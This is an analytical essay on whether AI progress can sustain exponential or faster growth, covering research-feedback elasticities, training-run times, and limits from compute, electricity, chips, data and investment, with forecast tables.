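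Tadepalli's baseline counts only staff as research effort. Total research effort, including compute, grew by about 1.15 a year on the same logarithmic scale, based on the figures for OpenAI in Ho and Whitfill's work. Using that total would cut the efficiency return to 0.8. The capability return looks safer but relies on stronger assumptions. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, and AI systems still fail some tasks much shorter than their time horizon. Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even if both returns were above 1.

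### Training runs that take months

Even with more researchers and better ideas, a new model still takes time to train. Chan and colleagues estimate that the longest training runs last three months or more.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines "generation time" as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. He proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If they can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite improvement.

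This is a strong objection to infinite growth, but it does little to rule out very fast growth. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency, and generation times fall from 12 months to six and then to three, where they stay. Efficiency then grows 16-fold a year, which is exponential growth on constant hardware, something Hawkins thought impossible. If each generation improved efficiency by a larger factor than the last, growth would be faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time.

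Ord thinks it plausible that AI research will first accelerate as machines take over from people and shorten each generation. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential than before, then level off as AI systems approach some limit. He expects a minimum generation time because the fast loops improve only a small part of the system. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same.

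Companies may be able to avoid some of the wait for training runs. They can repeatedly train an existing model further instead of starting again, and more efficient algorithms can shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion.

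*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a limited number of generations don't imply sustained acceleration. Ord's mathematical reason is that many growth formulas fit the same finite record, but only some lead to infinity.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling every friction separately. They ask how much research effort increases when models get better, and whether the resulting algorithms improve the next models enough to keep the process going. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

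r × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

All three terms are elasticities. For the first, Cunningham and colleagues use their rough estimate of 1, and for the last, the elasticity of 6.5 based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must therefore be above 1 / 6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. (This is a continuously compounded rate, equal to about 17 per cent in ordinary terms.)

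That is above the 9 per cent they estimate for recent models. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which at 9 per cent a point raises research effort by just under half. But with an r of 1, the next doubling needs twice the effort. The loop therefore speeds up progress, but not enough to keep it accelerating without more chips or people.

The 9 per cent comes from comparing the rise in model scores with the productivity gain that staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineers were still unclear. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, Claude would have had to make them about 12 times as productive.

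Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would reduce the 9 per cent to about 4 per cent. People's work is also only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than their productivity does. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to have grown during that time.

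The result is just as sensitive to r. If r is 1.9, the highest central estimate for AI in Ho and Whitfill's work, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent a point, and the present loop would already be strong enough. If r is 0.7, roughly what that estimate becomes if algorithms improve more slowly on fixed compute, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. The calibration helps organise the evidence, but I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 9 and 15 per cent.

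Chan and colleagues cite this calibration and are more worried by it. They agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close. They conclude that a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence. This modest conclusion is a good reason to prepare for an explosion but a weak reason to expect one, because they call the evidence on compute mixed and have only a theoretical model to suggest that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent it.

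If the loop becomes strong enough, Hawkins' claim fails for as long as the acceleration lasts, because AI could keep improving while the number of chips and human researchers stayed constant. An acceleration below that threshold would give his claim only limited support, since the same growth in chips would still produce much faster progress than before. Revenue from better AI can also pay for more chips, but that growth uses more resources.

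### Faster progress on tasks that are easy to check

An acceleration might be confined to tasks where a computer can quickly check the quality of the work. AI systems learn well from many attempts with clear feedback, which much of AI research provides. For example, an agent can change a program, run it and measure whether it got faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which the wider economy needs but the feedback loop does not.

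Amdahl's law applies to algorithmic progress too. If AI cuts the compute needed for half of a training run to almost nothing but can't improve the rest, the run as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Some improvements also have low ceilings. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that end unless AI learns to improve the slower parts too.

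Broad capabilities may depend on information that no amount of computing can supply. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may have to rely on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. Ord adds that even with unlimited effective compute, today's kinds of AI might remain weak in fields where no program can grade their work. This is close to Hawkins' later argument that faster thinking can't speed up learning when a machine has to wait for experiments.

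But narrow progress may lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system searching for better benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples. AI could then improve quickly even in fields where each example takes a long time to collect.

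## Can compute, power and money keep growing exponentially?

AI companies are buying chips, electricity and data centres at exponentially growing rates, without waiting to see how far algorithms can improve on fixed hardware. Even if exponential growth in capability needs exponentially growing resources, as Hawkins thought, it can continue for as long as companies can get those resources. Most published forecasts put the first serious limits between 2027 and the early 2030s.

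### How fast each input is growing

Epoch AI tracks most of these inputs. The table gives its latest estimates as of late 2026.

| Input | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total computing power of all AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Training compute of the largest language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
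| Cost of training them | Recent trend | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | Since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Capital spending by five large cloud companies | 2023 to early 2026 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Growth in chip sales has slowed. The computing power sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may just be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

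Capital spending, which pays for buildings and equipment, has not slowed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips for two reasons, and neither can last. One is that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent range of 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers compensated by using more chips.

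The other reason is that the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 per cent of the total within five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's supply.

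### Older forecasts were too cautious

In the early 2020s, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that growth in compute might already be slowing because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion in the data moving between processors. It was almost certain that developers couldn't overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace. By its figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Compute for the largest language models has grown at nearly the same pace since 2020.

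Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* made a more optimistic forecast in 2024. It concluded that developers could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. It also estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by then:

| Constraint | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|
| Electricity for one site | 500 to 15,000 |
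| Electricity for a network of US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within the computer system | 150,000 to 5 million |

So far, this forecast has held up where anyone can check it. It assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year. At that rate, a run in July 2025 would have used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Grok 4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times GPT-4's total. But Grok 4 remained the largest known run long afterwards, and companies often keep their training compute secret. Training compute would have to grow roughly threefold a year after Grok 4 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030.

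### Electricity

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts for a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI assumed that chips would be four times as efficient by then, that using shorter numbers would double their efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

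That is only half a per cent of the 1,200 gigawatts that American power stations can produce, but getting so much power to one company in time is difficult. New gas or solar plants for AI would take three to five years to arrange, and the power infrastructure would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips. Electricity is therefore more likely to delay growth in the next few years than to stop it.

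Data centres have grown faster than implied by the forecast, in which sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. The largest site is already close to 1 gigawatt, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would reach 5 gigawatts in late 2028. All the world's AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

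Growth has to slow eventually, because if the same trend continued until 2035, a single data centre would need as much power as all the power stations in the United States can produce today.

### Chips and the time it takes to build

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for 2025 points to two main problems in producing AI chips that year: advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. Making the processors themselves was a smaller problem.

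Computing capacity was still in short supply in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. Fitzgerald reports that in October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

Still, the 2024 forecast may also prove too cautious about chips. It assumed that one company could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a training run in 2030. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million in total by the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of them that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 340 million by the end of 2028.

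Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of chips. A very large data centre takes one to three years. An investment of $300 billion would probably require new chip factories, which take four or five years.

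Investors want to see whether one project pays off before they fund another ten times as large, so investment grows more slowly when they have to wait longer for results. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the wait. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

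OpenAI's spending has not followed this pattern yet. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies can also build faster than usual. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But if a company needs a new chip factory in two years and nobody has started building it, the company can't do much to speed it up.

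### Data

Compute can grow faster than data, since under Hoffmann's rule ten times the compute needs only about 3.2 times as much text. Even so, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need around 800 trillion tokens if its developers used 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, much of which is probably not worth training on.

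Epoch AI's 2024 forecast includes images, video and repeated use of the same text, which gives the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. 400 trillion would be too few for the training run Epoch forecasts. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage of text fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. Generating this data takes more compute, and the approach helps less with tasks whose results no program can check.

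### When would AI investment reach a tenth of world output?

AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Suppose that it is exactly 1 per cent at the end of 2026, that it then grows by 70 per cent a year, and that world output grows by 5 per cent a year in dollars. The time it takes to reach 10 per cent is:

ln(10) / ln(1.70 / 1.05) ≈ 4.8 years

AI investment would therefore reach a tenth of world output in late 2031. The table also shows what would happen if investment grew half as fast.

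| Share of world output | Investment grows 70% a year | Investment grows 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2030 | 2033 |
| 10% | 2031 | 2036 |
| 25% | 2033 | 2039 |
| 100% | 2036 | 2045 |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its economic output, including what it spends on houses, roads and factories. On the present trend, AI would need all of that investment by 2033. Halving the growth rate would delay this by only six years.

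The leading companies would hit the limit even sooner if they tried to keep quadrupling their compute each year once they used most of the world's chips. Chips deliver 49 per cent more computing per dollar each year, so total spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year and would reach a tenth of world output by mid-2029. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

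Financial analysts expect spending to level off much earlier. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But such forecasts have a poor record. According to The Next Web (2026), the consensus forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July.

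Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed level. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, the same budget would buy about seven times as much computing power after five years.

### Can companies find the money?

The large cloud companies used to pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 this cash has grown by about 23 per cent a year at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle combined, while their capital spending has grown by 70 per cent a year. If these trends continue, their combined spending would overtake the cash they generate around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle has already passed that point, and Microsoft would be the last to reach it, in 2028.

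These companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its lifetime. But further growth depends increasingly on outside money, and FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases.

So far, investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5 per cent.

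Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information instead calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion and that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, for a total of nearly $7 trillion. These views conflict less than they seem to, because one large loan doesn't show that investors would make a hundred. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that funding will sustain the current pace only until about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute.

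### Can AI pay for its own growth?

Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the models better still. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model of AI progress. They build on Davidson and colleagues (2026), who combined economic feedback loops with a general theory of how innovations in different technologies support one another.

A simplified version shows how much the strength of this loop matters. Suppose AI companies spend a fixed share of their revenue on compute, and that 1 per cent more compute raises revenue by e per cent. Spending then grows e times as fast as compute. Compute grows as fast as spending plus the improvement in chips, so its growth rate, g, settles where:

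g = e × g + p, which gives g = p / (1 − e)

Here p is the growth rate of computing per dollar. The table uses the recent rate of 49 per cent a year.

| e | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5-fold | None |
| ½ | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| ¾ | 4.9-fold | 3.3-fold |

If e is 1 or more, growth keeps accelerating until something else runs short. Better algorithms strengthen the loop by raising revenue from the same chips.

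Anthropic's figures suggest a very strong loop. Its annualised revenue was about $9 billion when 2025 ended and had passed $47 billion by the following May. According to Epoch AI, its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Revenue has thus grown faster than spending on compute and could now cover it, though not necessarily the company's other costs. But some of this revenue came from customers starting to use AI agents or switching from competitors, and neither can continue forever.

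The loop looks much weaker for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February, bringing the two companies' combined figure to very roughly $70 billion, while AI investment approached $1 trillion, though that investment also serves other customers and will last for several years. At the five cloud companies, capital spending has grown by 70 per cent a year and cash from operations by 23 per cent, so cash has risen by only about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in spending. This cash comes from all their businesses, and new data centres take time to earn money, so the true value of e could be higher. But until cash catches up with spending, lenders' expectations are driving much of the growth.

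Even a strong loop would support Hawkins' claim about resources, because it would still depend on buying exponentially growing amounts of hardware and power. The loop would only keep those resources affordable for longer.

### What a slowdown would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how METR's time horizon would respond if compute grew more slowly. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithms improve according to the Jones model with experimental compute as the only research input. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Under these assumptions, that is possible only if:

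growth rate of time horizon = a × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here a is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, and r is the return to research effort. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a is 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and they take an r of 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. The logarithm of the time horizon should therefore grow nearly as fast as the logarithm of compute, and halving the growth rate of compute should halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

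They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

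These delays depend on the returns to compute staying constant. There are hints in the data from the two model families that returns diminish. If so, a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. Treating human researchers as a second input matters much less. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

However, the model fits events since 2025 badly. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. In this model, that would require compute to grow more than tenfold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold in 2025. Either something else sped up, such as reinforcement learning, better data or research by AI systems, or the latest time horizons overstate the improvement. The forecast is still a useful warning about what happens if compute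 is the main bottleneck, but its dates already look too late.

### Could better algorithms make up for slower growth?

The biggest disagreement is about what happens to algorithms when spending stops growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 1.5-fold a year from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms. On these estimates, if spending stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithms improve only 1.4-fold a year and effective compute grows about 2.1-fold.

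| Scenario | Effective compute after five years | Points gained per year on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Investment keeps growing | 180,000-fold | 16 |
| Investment levels off, algorithms unaffected | 1,800-fold | 10 |
| Investment levels off, algorithms slow too | 41-fold | 5 |

The last column assumes a gain of 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The first row is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In the third row, progress would be slightly slower than the 6 points a year gained by models without reasoning.

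Genewein and colleagues expect large effects even without growth in investment. They calculate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year, so a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast as before, which the other side doubts.

Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* puts much more weight on shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. It expects the trends in AI's economic impact to slow by default and rejects the idea that software alone could speed them up tenfold. CSET expected better hardware and algorithms to offset a slowdown only partly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives reasons for finding the compute objection unconvincing, though it describes itself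 as a rough research note.

If investment stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold to make up for it fully. That rate is within the range of recent estimates of algorithmic progress, but those estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. Past gains depended on scale, which is a reason to expect a slowdown. However, models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, so the slowdown may be milder than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

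AI systems could supply the extra research effort, but they also need chips. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. If the supply of chips stopped growing, these agents would increasingly compete for compute with experiments, training runs and paying customers.
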